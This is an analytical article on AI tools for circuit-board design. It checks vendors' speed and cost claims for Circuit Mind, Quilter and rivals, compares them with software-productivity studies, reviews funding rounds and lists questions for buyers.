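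Quilter compares its 38.5 hours of cleanup with the 428 hours that professional designers quoted, which is 11 times as long. The cleanup figure excludes placement and hand routing on the module, which would normally be part of a layout job. It also excludes preparation. Quilter gives no hours for that, but says a human layout engineer would need much the same preparation. The baseboard is therefore the fairer comparison, with 12 hours of cleanup against a quote of 238. The quote is an estimate, but it would have to be far too high for the saving on that board to disappear.

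The module is weaker evidence of how the software would perform on a customer's board, because the developers had spent weeks or months adjusting the software to this one design, which most customers can't expect. A better test would be to run the unchanged software on a new board of similar difficulty.

The computer worked the first time the engineers switched it on. Quilter's *Validating an AI-Designed Computer* (2025) reports that the computer started Linux and ran its memory at full speed. It also handled a camera, a display and a network connection at the same time without crashing, and several copies of the boards behaved alike. This is strong evidence that the layout was basically sound, since fast memory is sensitive to poor routing. But the memory controller can compensate for small imperfections, so a successful start doesn't show how much margin is left. At publication, Quilter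 still had to test the computer's expansion link, heat, radio interference, signal margins and long-term reliability.

The board also needed a lot of software before it was useful as a desktop computer. Quilter's *Building Firmware for an AI-Laid-out Computer* (2026) describes three changes that engineers had to make to the Chromium browser before the computer could join a video call. The processor was too slow to compress the video without its dedicated hardware. The calls kept the memory, camera and power supply under load for longer than the first tests had.

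AI did the layout for what Quilter calls the first computer designed by AI (Nijhawan, 2026), but the circuit was NXP's. In a test by Zou and colleagues, AI generated the circuit for a power converter and an engineer laid it out by hand. The converter worked the first time. Neither project used AI for both the schematic and the layout to get from a written description to working hardware.

### Signing off the recorder

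Electronic Specifier argues that a generated schematic should come with its requirements, assumptions, physical constraints and open issues, so that engineers can tell what someone has actually verified. For the audio recorder, an engineer could approve the work in this order and keep a record at each step:

1. Requirements and assumptions. The engineer settles the recording time, the audio format and where transcription happens. The record is a numbered list that gives the source of each requirement and names the person who accepted each assumption, with the 70-minute calculation beside the memory chip.
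2. Exact part numbers. Two versions of a chip can differ by one letter at the end of the part number and have different packages or pin positions. The record shows that the parts list, schematic symbol, copper pads and datasheet all refer to the same version, and that distributors have it in stock.
3. Power. The engineer adds up the average and peak currents for each mode, such as recording, sending and sleeping, and compares them with the limits of the battery and regulator. The record includes the calculation of the voltage drop and the state of every power switch at start-up.
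4. Layout. The record contains the DRC report, the reason for any exception, and a drawing of the board inside its case that shows the antenna's clearance and the microphone hole. For fast signals it also needs an electrical analysis of the finished tracks.
5. Prototype measurements. The engineer measures the supply voltage while the recorder is sending and saving audio at once, then closes the case and tests the radio range, the sound quality and the battery life. The record gives the results with the board's serial number and firmware version, since a firmware update can change the current peaks.

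AI can take over parts of these steps. *Multi-Agent AI Systems for Autonomous Signal Integrity Analysis* (Manukovsky, Shlepnev and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that build a 3D model of a board's connections, test it against the relevant standard and write a report without human help. These agents cover the electrical analysis in the fourth step, and they could have shown whether PCBRouteAgent's separated USB tracks were acceptable.

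A late change can undo an earlier approval. If the customer tries the prototype and asks for eight hours of recording, the engineer may choose a larger memory chip, which could have a different package and draw more current when it saves data. The engineer then has to recheck the part number, power calculation and layout, and repeat the prototype measurements on a new board.

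## Measuring the time and money saved

Dina reported the figures Circuit Mind gave for its customers' savings when it announced its funding in October 2026. According to the company, engineering teams at companies such as Emerson and Schneider Electric had cut design time from months to weeks, and their parts costs had fallen by 25%. Engineers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre in New Mexico, had finished one design in four hours instead of two weeks.

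"From months to weeks" is too vague to check. It could mean from two months to seven weeks or from six months to two weeks, and "design time" could cover the schematic alone or everything up to a working board. The 25% depends on which design the company compared against, and Dina doesn't report whether it is an average or one customer's best result. The Los Alamos figure is the most useful because it gives two durations for a single design.

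### The Los Alamos design

Circuit Mind titled its case study *How Los Alamos National Laboratory Saved 60 - 80 Hours with Circuit Mind*. That range is consistent with the other account, because cutting two 40-hour weeks to four hours saves 76 hours. If the engineers spent four hours with ACE, they expected to spend 64 to 84 hours by hand, so ACE made this part of the work 16 to 21 times faster.

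The width of the range suggests that somebody estimated the manual time. This is understandable, since a laboratory has little reason to draw the same schematic twice, but the saving is only as accurate as the estimate. ACE generates a design in minutes, so the engineers probably spent most of the four hours entering requirements and reviewing the result. If they still had to correct the schematic afterwards, the real saving was smaller.

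In February 2026 the company publicised what Cox called a "peer-reviewed assessment" by Los Alamos. His short article, which draws on a press release, doesn't identify the assessment's authors or reviewers, the board the authors designed or the method they compared it with, and it doesn't give the result. Peer review usually means that a journal asked outside experts to examine a paper, but a laboratory might use the term for a check by colleagues. The US Department of Energy, which oversees Los Alamos, also uses it for meetings where researchers present projects the department funds. Without the details missing from the article, the "peer-reviewed" label adds very little to the case study.

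### Bids and prototypes

*Circuit Mind B2B Case Studies & Customer Successes*, a directory page, lists four other customers: APAG, Design 1st, Ethiot and Nextech. The entries for APAG and Design 1st each name an engineer a prospective buyer could ask about the work, but they give no figures. Circuit Mind's *How Design 1st Accelerated Rapid Prototyping with AI-Powered Automation* is about prototypes, and *How Electronics Design Automation Fueled APAG's Rapid Bid* is about a bid to supply interior lighting for electric cars.

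Bidding may be one of the best uses for ACE. Adesanmi told Altium that customers often ask a design company whether it can meet a given limit on parts cost or power before hiring it. The company would need two or three weeks to work out the answer, and it might not win the contract. With ACE, it can draw a block diagram and get an estimate the same day.

Mistakes also matter less in a bid, because a wrong resistor can stop a board from working but hardly changes the price of the parts. The time saved is harder to measure, because a company that couldn't spare three weeks for unpaid work would probably have made a rough guess instead. In that case ACE improves the estimate but doesn't save three weeks.

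### From one stage to a whole project

A large saving in one stage can be a small saving for the project. Suppose a board takes 600 hours of engineering, including 80 hours to choose the parts and draw the schematic. If ACE cuts the 80 hours to four, that stage becomes 20 times faster, but the project still takes 524 hours, which is 12.7% less. The general formula is:

share of project time saved = f × (1 − 1/s)

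Here f is the stage's share of the project and s is how many times faster the stage becomes. With f = 80/600 and s = 20, the saving is 0.133 × 0.95 = 0.127, or 12.7%. Even a tool that drew the schematic instantly would save only 13.3%.

Layout often takes longer than the schematic. I-Connect007's *Quilter Unveils World's First Computer Designed by AI* repeats Quilter's optimistic claim that its software made layout 11 times faster. The last column of the table below applies that figure to a project with 240 hours of layout.

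| Stage | By hand | Faster schematic | Faster schematic and layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts and schematic | 80 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Layout | 240 hours | 240 hours | 22 hours |
| Requirements, review, firmware and testing | 280 hours | 280 hours | 280 hours |
| Total | 600 hours | 524 hours | 306 hours |
| Time saved | | 12.7% | 49% |

Even with both tools, the project takes about half as long as before. A schematic tool that is 20 times faster could cut a whole project from 13 weeks to three only if the schematic took up 81% of the original time. "Months to weeks" therefore probably refers to the early stages of design, unless the customers also avoided some respins.

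The same limit applies to the company's larger claims. The directory page says inventions can be built "over 100x faster". At 100 times the speed, the whole 600-hour project, including layout and testing, would take six hours. Adesanmi wrote that an engineer who designs ten circuits a year could design 100 with ACE. In a working year of 1,800 hours, ten circuits take 180 hours each. If ACE saves 76 hours on each one, the engineer can design about 17 a year. Designing 100 would mean finishing each in 18 hours. Adesanmi was more cautious when he spoke to Altium, and answered his own question about 100 circuits with "Probably, or maybe".

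A change in the number of respins could easily outweigh the hours saved on the schematic. Adesanmi told Altium that he had never seen a design work the first time and that each respin added a month. Saving 76 hours shortens a project by about two weeks if one engineer does the work, so preventing one respin would save twice as much time.

The difference in money is larger. At $75 an hour, 76 hours of labour cost $5,700, while Qiao and Dick cite an industry average of $44,000 for a respin. If engineers checked an automatic schematic less carefully than their own, and this raised the chance of a respin by 13 percentage points, the extra respins would cancel the labour savings. If ACE's checks lowered the chance by 13 points, the total saving would double.

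### Savings on parts

A 25% saving on a board with $40 of parts is $10 per board, or $100,000 over 10,000 boards. For a product made in large numbers, this can matter far more than the engineer's time, since the parts saving exceeds the $5,700 of labour after 570 boards. A laboratory that builds five boards would save only $50 on parts, so designing a board in four hours matters more to Los Alamos than saving on components.

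The measured saving depends on how good the first design was. Suppose ACE finds a version of a board with $30 of parts. If the first design used $40 of parts, ACE saves 25%. If a careful engineer had already cut the parts cost to $34, the same ACE design saves about 12%, or $4 a board, which comes to $40,000 over 10,000 boards. An engineer working to a deadline may never have looked for cheaper parts, so a comparison with that engineer's board makes the tool look better.

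The reported saving also depends on what else changed. Someone who started with the low-power version from Adesanmi's demonstration and switched to the cheap one could report a saving of about 50%, but the device would use 20 times as much power. A fair comparison has to hold the power limit, size and performance constant.

Prices also complicate the measurement, because ACE uses distributors' prices, while large manufacturers often negotiate their own. A part that is 20 cents cheaper in the software may cost more under a company's existing contract. EEJournal describes customers who choose a supplier by the lowest parts cost, and for them the relevant price is the one the supplier will pay.

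### What "37 times faster" leaves out

Academic researchers have made similar claims. On a poster for a Department of Energy review, Zou and colleagues described their PCBSchemaGen software as 37 times faster and 570 times cheaper than a human expert. They put its time and cost at about 2.4 minutes and $0.07 per schematic, compared with about two hours and $40 for a person with a PhD.

The cost ratio is right, since $40 ÷ $0.07 is 571. But two hours divided by 2.4 minutes is 50, so the time ratio of 37 must come from more exact times, perhaps about an hour and a half for the person. The $40 also implies a wage of $20 an hour, which is low for an expert. At $75 an hour, the person would cost $150 and the software would save even more.

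More importantly, the comparison excludes the time people spend checking the records for each chip, and Zou and colleagues treat schematic editing, layout and manufacture as outside the system's scope. The poster gives a pass rate of 77.5% for Gemini 3 Flash, the better of its two models. On battery-management and motor-control circuits, the pass rate was only 46.7%.

Suppose an engineer takes 15 minutes to review each schematic and redraws the failures by hand in two hours. The average time per schematic is then:

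2.4 + 15 + 0.225 × 120 = 44 minutes

A schematic drawn by hand and reviewed the same way takes 135 minutes, so the software makes the work about three times faster. At the 94% pass rate that the researchers later reached on a similar set of tasks, the work would be between five and six times faster. These are still large savings, but most of the remaining time is human work, which a faster model wouldn't reduce.

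### The comparison with software

At the October announcement, Adesanmi contrasted electronics with programming. "Software teams are shipping 100 times faster with AI," he said, and named the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code and the company Cognition as examples.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose developers used Cursor and Claude Code without spending limits. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to double the number of pull requests they completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and accounted for other changes at the company by using colleagues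 whose AI use hadn't changed as a comparison group.

A developer's output rose by about 12% when they began using the tools and kept rising with practice. The company came close to its target only in April 2026, ten months after setting it. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so the extra speed didn't cause an obvious fall in quality. He and colleagues consider the company an unusually favourable case and treat the result as closer to an upper bound than an average.

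*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through to the release of finished software. Tools that complete a line as the developer types raised coding activity by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%, according to Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity*. App stores received more new apps, but total downloads didn't rise.

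The researchers attribute the gap to work that people still do, such as reviewing and testing. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that extra AI effort is a poor replacement for human effort. A standard economic formula shows what this implies if the two are equally important at the start:

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

A is the amount of AI effort and H is the amount of human effort, and both start at 1. The exponent of −3 comes from the elasticity, since 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. If H stays the same, raising A from 1 to 2.8 increases output by 24%, and raising it from 1 to 100 increases output by 26%. The equal weights are only illustrative, but the example shows how a team could get 100 times as much work from AI and release hardly anything extra.

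Adesanmi's figure may be true of single tasks, but it isn't true of what teams ship. An MIT economist told Eastwood that developers report doing in minutes what used to take a day, and cutting eight hours to five minutes is a 96-fold improvement. Even the volume of code grew much less than that in LeadDev's *AI isn’t making developers more productive* (2026). It rose by 741%, to a little over eight times the original volume, while releases rose by 20%. Models have improved since these studies, but a team that had doubled its output would still have to become another 50 times faster to match Adesanmi's figure.

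Circuit boards will probably benefit less than software from the same improvement in design speed, because a hardware team has to wait for a factory to make a correction that a software team could release the same day. Engineers could also face the same overload as the reviewers in He and colleagues' study. Adesanmi told Altium that ACE can run ten versions of a design in parallel, but somebody then has to compare them and review the chosen one.

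### A trial that could settle the question

In a good trial, engineers would design boards from the same specifications with and without ACE, and researchers would randomly assign who uses it for which board. Random assignment matters because people who choose a new tool often differ from those who don't. At the company He and colleagues studied, early users of AI were completing far more pull requests than their coworkers before they started using it. Customers may also choose ACE for the projects that suit it best.

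The organisers should time the work instead of asking engineers how much time they saved. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed they had been 20% faster, according to the blog post *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn’t moved*. The AI tools in that trial are now old, but people may be just as bad at estimating the time they save with new ones.

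*TypedSchematics* (2025) timed circuit design directly on a small scale. Participants connected ready-made circuit blocks in Fusion 360, an ordinary ECAD tool, and in a new tool that warns of common connection errors. This took an average of 16.58 minutes in Fusion 360 and 4.2 minutes in the new tool, which was 3.9 times faster. Layout took 2.9 and 2.5 minutes, which was not a significant difference. For both stages together, the new tool was 2.9 times faster. The exercise was too short to show what happens over weeks of work, but timing both stages avoids overstating the total saving.

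For the ACE trial, each engineer could design two boards of similar difficulty, one with ACE and one without, in random order. Everyone would need some training with ACE first. For the board without ACE, engineers should be able to use their normal tools, including a general-purpose language model, because a customer who didn't buy ACE would use those. The organisers would record all the hours from receiving the requirements to having a board that passes its tests, including time spent correcting ACE's output.

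Reviewers would then look for faults without knowing how the engineer made each schematic. ACE's drawings might have a recognisable style, so the organisers should first put all the schematics into the same format. They should also price every parts list on the same day and for the same quantity, and reject any design that misses its power or size limit. Finally, they would build the boards and count the respins.

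The number of engineers depends on how much the results vary:

engineers needed = (2.8 × standard deviation ÷ expected saving)²

The factor of 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real saving at the usual 5% significance level. If the expected saving is 76 hours and the difference in time between an engineer's two boards has a standard deviation of 150 hours, the trial needs 31 engineers. With 600-hour projects, they would work almost 35,000 hours in total, at a cost of about $2.6 million. Boards that took a tenth as long would cut the cost to about $260,000, if the saving and the variation shrank in proportion.

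Measuring the effect on respins takes a larger trial, because each board either needs one or doesn't. To detect a fall from 50% to 30% in the share of boards that need a respin, the organisers would need about 90 boards designed with ACE and 90 without. Few companies would pay for 180 boards just to test a tool. But a large customer designs many boards anyway, so it could randomly choose which projects use ACE and record the hours, parts costs and respins for a year or two.

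## Comparing Circuit Mind with its rivals

An engineering team can buy AI products for drawing a schematic, checking it or laying out the board. It can also use a general-purpose language model to operate a free ECAD tool such as KiCad, or pay a company that uses AI to deliver finished boards. Circuit Mind sells ACE for drawing schematics and AVE for checking them, so each product has its own rivals.

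### Products for each stage

| Product | Stage | Method | Input | Output | Existing tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Mind ACE | Parts and schematic | Solver, component library and AI agents | Block diagram and requirements | Schematic and parts list | Exports to Altium Designer, OrCAD and others |
| CELUS | Parts and schematic | AI selects prepared circuits | Block diagram, description or sketch | Schematic and parts list | Exports to ECAD tools, including Siemens's |
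| Circuit Mind AVE | Checking | AI agents | Schematic, datasheets and company rules | Findings | Works in the team's own tools |
| AllSpice DRCY | Checking | AI agents | Schematic and datasheets | Findings with datasheet pages | Reads ECAD files |
| Quilter | Layout | Trained placement and routing software, with physics checks | Schematic, board outline and constraints | Ranked layouts | Returns ECAD files |
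| Diode | Whole board, as a service | Claude drafts the circuit as code and engineers review it | Customer's specification | Manufactured boards | Produces KiCad projects |
| Language model with KiCad | Schematic and layout | The model operates KiCad | Written request or schematic | KiCad files | Works in KiCad |

CELUS is the closest rival to ACE. According to CELUS's *How AI is Reshaping Electronics Design*, an engineer can build a block diagram by hand, type a description or upload a rough sketch. The software then looks for prepared circuits, called CUBOs, that suit each block, and connects them into a schematic. Siemens' *AI in the engineer's seat*, a write-up of a podcast with CELUS's Antonio Becerra Esteban, explains that each CUBO contains a schematic, an interface and parts data, and that users can trace it to its original sources.

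A prepared circuit already includes its supporting resistors and capacitors, so the software has fewer connections to get wrong, but the choice of parts is more limited. If every prepared power circuit in the library draws 50 microamps when idle, none suits the vaccine logger, which can use only 25 microamps on average. ACE's solver can pick an individual regulator if its library includes a suitable one. Neither company appears to have published how often its schematics are correct, so a team would have to try both on the same block diagram.

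AllSpice has published much more about how its checker, DRCY, works than Circuit Mind has about AVE. The trade magazine PCD&F lists the faults DRCY looks for, including wrong packages, parts fitted backwards and signals too weak for the chips they drive. Cadstrom and CADY also compete in checking. A team that designs with ACE might get a more independent check from one of these companies than from AVE. If AVE uses ACE's component library, a wrong pin number there could cause a fault in the schematic that AVE then misses.

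The established ECAD makers are both partners and possible competitors. Siemens already sells conventional schematic analysis and an AI agent. It has also linked its layout tools to CELUS, so a CELUS schematic transfers to Siemens's software once an engineer approves it. Esteban described this as getting "from idea to prototype in a day", which can't include the time needed to manufacture the board. Altium promotes both startups. It interviewed Adesanmi in 2024, and Peterson (2025), in *CELUS*, introduced a similar interview with a CELUS engineer.

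Quilter doesn't compete with Circuit Mind yet, since a team could draw a schematic in ACE and send it to Quilter for layout. Quilter trained its software by trial and error on artificial boards. The software produces dozens to hundreds of candidate layouts and checks, for example, whether fast tracks have continuous copper beneath them to carry the return current. The two companies would become rivals if Circuit Mind used its new funding to move into layout.

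Diode sells the finished board instead of the software. Ur Rehman's *Teaching Claude To Design Circuit Boards That Ship* describes how Claude turns a customer's request into a specification, finds suitable modules in Diode's private library and joins them into a first design. Many modules come with a tested layout, so the engineers mainly have to connect them and review the result. A customer with no electronics engineers may prefer Diode to ACE, which still needs someone to review and complete the schematic.

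### What a general model can do in KiCad

On 4 September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with a video of the model placing components and routing copper tracks in KiCad. The run took just under three minutes. Quilter's *Can LLMs Design PCBs?* (2026) points out that OpenAI published no score for board design and that the video doesn't show whether the board would work. Quilter sells a competing product, but it is right that one successful demonstration is weak evidence of reliability.

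Quilter also argues that language models are badly suited to layout. Engineers can't judge a placement until they try to route it, yet a model working in KiCad usually places all the parts before routing them. Few professional layouts are public, so models have little to learn from. A model can call a physics program to check its work, but Quilter expects it to have trouble turning the results into changes on the board.

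The last objection already looks too pessimistic about routing, since Claude Opus 5.5 used a router's reports to repair failed connections in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. Those tests didn't involve placement, so Quilter's point about placement still stands.

Quilter reports that Astra scored 69.3%, give or take 10 points, on EEBench, a set of 13 circuit-design tasks that uses simulation. Technical performance counts for 65% of the score and cost, relative to a reference parts list, counts for 35%, so the score is not the share of circuits that worked. If it is a simple weighted sum, a model could get 69.3% with full technical marks and 12% of the marks for cost, or with full marks for cost and 53% of the technical marks. A buyer would need to see the two parts separately. EEBench also doesn't test layout, and the company that built it, atopile, sells a tool that lets AI agents design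 boards in code.

A board design can also open normally and look plausible but not work. *EDA Bench* is designed to expose such failures. It has 35 tasks in which agents rebuild open-source boards in KiCad, and it tests whether each new board behaves electrically like the original.

### The $25 million in proportion

Circuit Mind's Series A is in the middle of the range for companies that use AI to design boards.

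| Company | Product | Round | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Mind | Boards | $18.5 million | October 2026 |
| Flux | Boards | $27 million | February 2026 |
| Quilter | Boards | $25 million | October 2025 |
| Diode | Boards | $11.4 million | July 2025 |
| CELUS | Boards | $25 million | 2022 |
| Vinci | Physics simulation for chips and hardware | $250 million | October 2026 |
| Agentrys | Chips | $24.5 million (two rounds) | August 2026 |
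| ChipAgents | Chips | $60 million | July 2026 |
| Architect Labs | Chips | $24 million | June 2026 |

Flux, which sells an AI design platform, combined two rounds in its announcement, as Circuit Mind did. Flux (2026) reported a total of $37 million, including an earlier $10 million it had not previously disclosed. The company called the $10 million a Series A, while SiliconANGLE's *Flux nabs $37M to automate printed circuit board development with AI* (2026) called it a seed round. Flux also reported more than a million sign-ups, but people who sign up don't necessarily pay or build anything.

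Quilter (2025) raised $25 million in a Series B led by Index Ventures. Andreessen Horowitz led Diode's smaller round, according to PCB Directory's *Diode Computers Develops AI-Powered Tools to Revolutionize PCB Design and Manufacturing*. CELUS raised $25 million in a single round four years before Circuit Mind announced its funding.

Some companies in chip design have raised far more than Circuit Mind. ChipAgents, which makes AI agents that design and test chips, has raised about $134 million, four times Circuit Mind's total, according to *Nvidia partner ChipAgents raises $60M for agentic chip design* (Stanciuc, 2026). Besides that $60 million, ChipAgents had raised $21 million in October 2025 and $50 million in February 2026, so only about $3 million came from elsewhere. The name of a funding round is a poor guide to its size, since Evertiq's *US firm ChipAgents expands Series A funding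 to $134 million* (2026) treats the whole sum as one expanded Series A.

Chip designers create the circuit inside a piece of silicon, which may contain billions of transistors, while board designers buy finished chips and connect them. Designing a chip takes years and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Architect Labs raises $24M for AI custom chip design* (Dina, 2026). If a chip project costs $200 million, a tool that saves 1% is worth $2 million to the customer. The 600-hour board project in the earlier example costs $45,000 in labour at $75 an hour, so that 1% saving equals the labour cost of about 44 such boards. A company selling board software therefore needs many more customers to earn the same revenue.

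Some chip-design startups have raised more modest sums. Architect Labs raised $24 million in a seed round. Metinko (2026) reported in *Agentrys raises $24.5M for agentic chip design* that Agentrys, led by a former Nvidia researcher, had raised $24.5 million. That total included a $19.1 million seed round and $5.4 million raised earlier, according to Pulse 2.0's *Agentrys Raises $24.5 Million As Agentic Chip Design Platform Tops 90%*. Both companies raised about as much as Circuit Mind did in its two latest rounds, but at an earlier stage.

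### What a funding round shows

A funding round shows that investors think the company could become much more valuable, even if they don't think it's likely. Suppose an investor sees a 10% chance that a stake will grow thirtyfold and a 90% chance that it will become worthless. The average return is three times the investment, so buying the stake makes sense even though the investor will probably lose the money.

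Investors often see private sales figures and speak to customers before they commit, so a funding round is some evidence that a business is promising. But their public explanations for investing are mostly about the future. When Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) announced its investment in Diode, it described how slowly circuit boards are made today and what it expected to change.

Vinci illustrates the gap between expectations and use. It raised its $250 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion, and its chief executive said the next step was to go from two pilot deployments to 20 (Dina, 2026, *Chip simulation startup Vinci raises $250m at a $1.5bn valuation*). Although two pilots can convince investors that a product has potential, they are too few to show how it performs across the industry.

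The money gives Circuit Mind time to improve its product. If each employee costs $200,000 a year, including an office and computing, $18.5 million would pay for about 30 extra people for three years. That is enough to build a good deal of software, though Siemens could easily match it.

Circuit Mind doesn't appear to have disclosed its valuation, revenue or number of customers. Series A investors often buy between 15% and 25% of a company, which would value Circuit Mind at between $74 million and $123 million after the round, but this is only a guess. In October the company counted unnamed "Fortune 5 companies" among its users, Dina reported. The term normally means the five largest American companies by revenue. Their use could range from a trial by one team to a contract covering every engineer, which would bring in very different amounts of money.

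### Whether a specialist can keep its lead

Circuit Mind's best defence is probably the information its models can draw on. ACE has a library of components that people have checked, while a general model has to read datasheets afresh or rely on someone else's records. Tests by Zou and colleagues showed how heavily a model can depend on such records.

Customers' own rules may be harder to copy. Suppose an aerospace company has spent a year entering its approved parts, safety margins and lessons from past failures into AVE. Even if a rival's checker were equally good, the company would have to transfer those rules and retest them before switching. This advantage would be weaker if customers could export their rules as a plain document, because a language model could probably adapt them for another tool in a few days.

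Links to existing software also help, because engineers can keep using the ECAD tools they know, but this advantage is fragile. If Altium built its own version of ACE, Circuit Mind would depend on a direct competitor for its stock and price data and for one of the tools its customers use to finish their boards. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, argues that established makers of chip-design tools can add AI features to their packages at low cost to keep startups out, and the same reasoning applies to circuit boards.

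The component library is also getting cheaper to reproduce. Ur Rehman reports that Diode had Claude read datasheets and draft about 250 reference designs in two weeks, with automatic checks followed by human review. Each design is a circuit for using a chip, so it contains more than a component record. If an engineer needs four hours to check one record, 10,000 records take 40,000 hours and cost $3 million at $75 an hour. A startup with $18.5 million could afford that, and an established ECAD maker certainly could. If better models cut the checking time to one hour per record, the cost falls to $750,000.

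General models are also improving quickly. The site daily.dev, summarising a post by Anthropic, reports that engineers preferred Claude Sonnet 4.5's reference designs to those of earlier versions eight times out of ten. This preference doesn't prove that the circuits work, and much stronger models have appeared since. Zou and colleagues' published method did well even with Gemma, a freely available model, so a capable team can already build a basic schematic generator without paying a specialist. The team would still need to maintain the software and check the chip records.

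Better models help Circuit Mind as well as its competitors. If AVE can switch to a stronger model, it should find more faults without the company having to rebuild the rest of the system. But better models become a threat to Circuit Mind when a customer can get nearly the same result from a general model and a folder of datasheets.

That will probably happen first for small boards with common chips, where models already do well and a mistake costs little. A specialist has a better chance with large companies that use hundreds of approved parts, have strict rules and lose a lot of money when a board fails. Emerson and Schneider Electric are customers of this kind. Even there, Circuit Mind will have to keep improving its data and checks, because its current library won't protect it for long.

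### Questions a buyer should ask

**Does the library cover our parts?** A library's coverage of the buyer's own boards matters more than its total number of components. The buyer can send the supplier the parts lists from its last ten designs and ask which chips are missing. Even high coverage can leave gaps in most designs. If the library includes 95% of a company's chips and a board uses 20 of them, the chance that it has all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, assuming the gaps are random. The buyer therefore also needs to know how long it takes to add a missing chip and who checks the new entry.

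**Who can see our designs?** A schematic can reveal a product long before its launch. Buyers should ask whether the supplier sends designs to an outside language-model company, how long each company keeps them, and whether either uses them for training. The answers may depend on the price plan. Quilter says it keeps commercial customers' designs out of its training, but uses designs from its free version to generate artificial training problems. It can run its software in a customer's own cloud account for work covered by US arms-export rules.

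A team can test whether it can take a design back out of a supplier's software by exporting a schematic, generating a new netlist in its own ECAD tool and comparing it with the original. It should also change a part after the export and see whether the supplier's software can read the edited file. If it can't, the engineers must give up automatic redesign or repeat their edits after each redesign. Files in a common ECAD format also protect the team if the supplier closes or a competitor buys it.

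Suppliers generally leave responsibility for a tool's mistakes with the engineer. In Siemens' *Trust is good, control is better*, Esteban said that engineers "have to be the owners of every step, of every decision". Ur Rehman writes that Diode's reviewer can miss faults and can't guarantee that a board is ready for production. Software contracts often limit a supplier's liability to the fees the customer has paid. Under such a limit, a team that pays $20,000 a year could recover less than half the cost of a $44,000 respin caused by a missed fault, even if the supplier accepts the blame.

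A buyer could instead ask the supplier to pay for respins caused by specific faults, such as swapped pins or a wrong regulator voltage. If the checker misses one of these on 5% of boards and each miss costs $44,000, the guarantee would cost the supplier an average of $2,200 per board. A supplier will find it hard to price this guarantee unless it has measured how often its product misses such faults.
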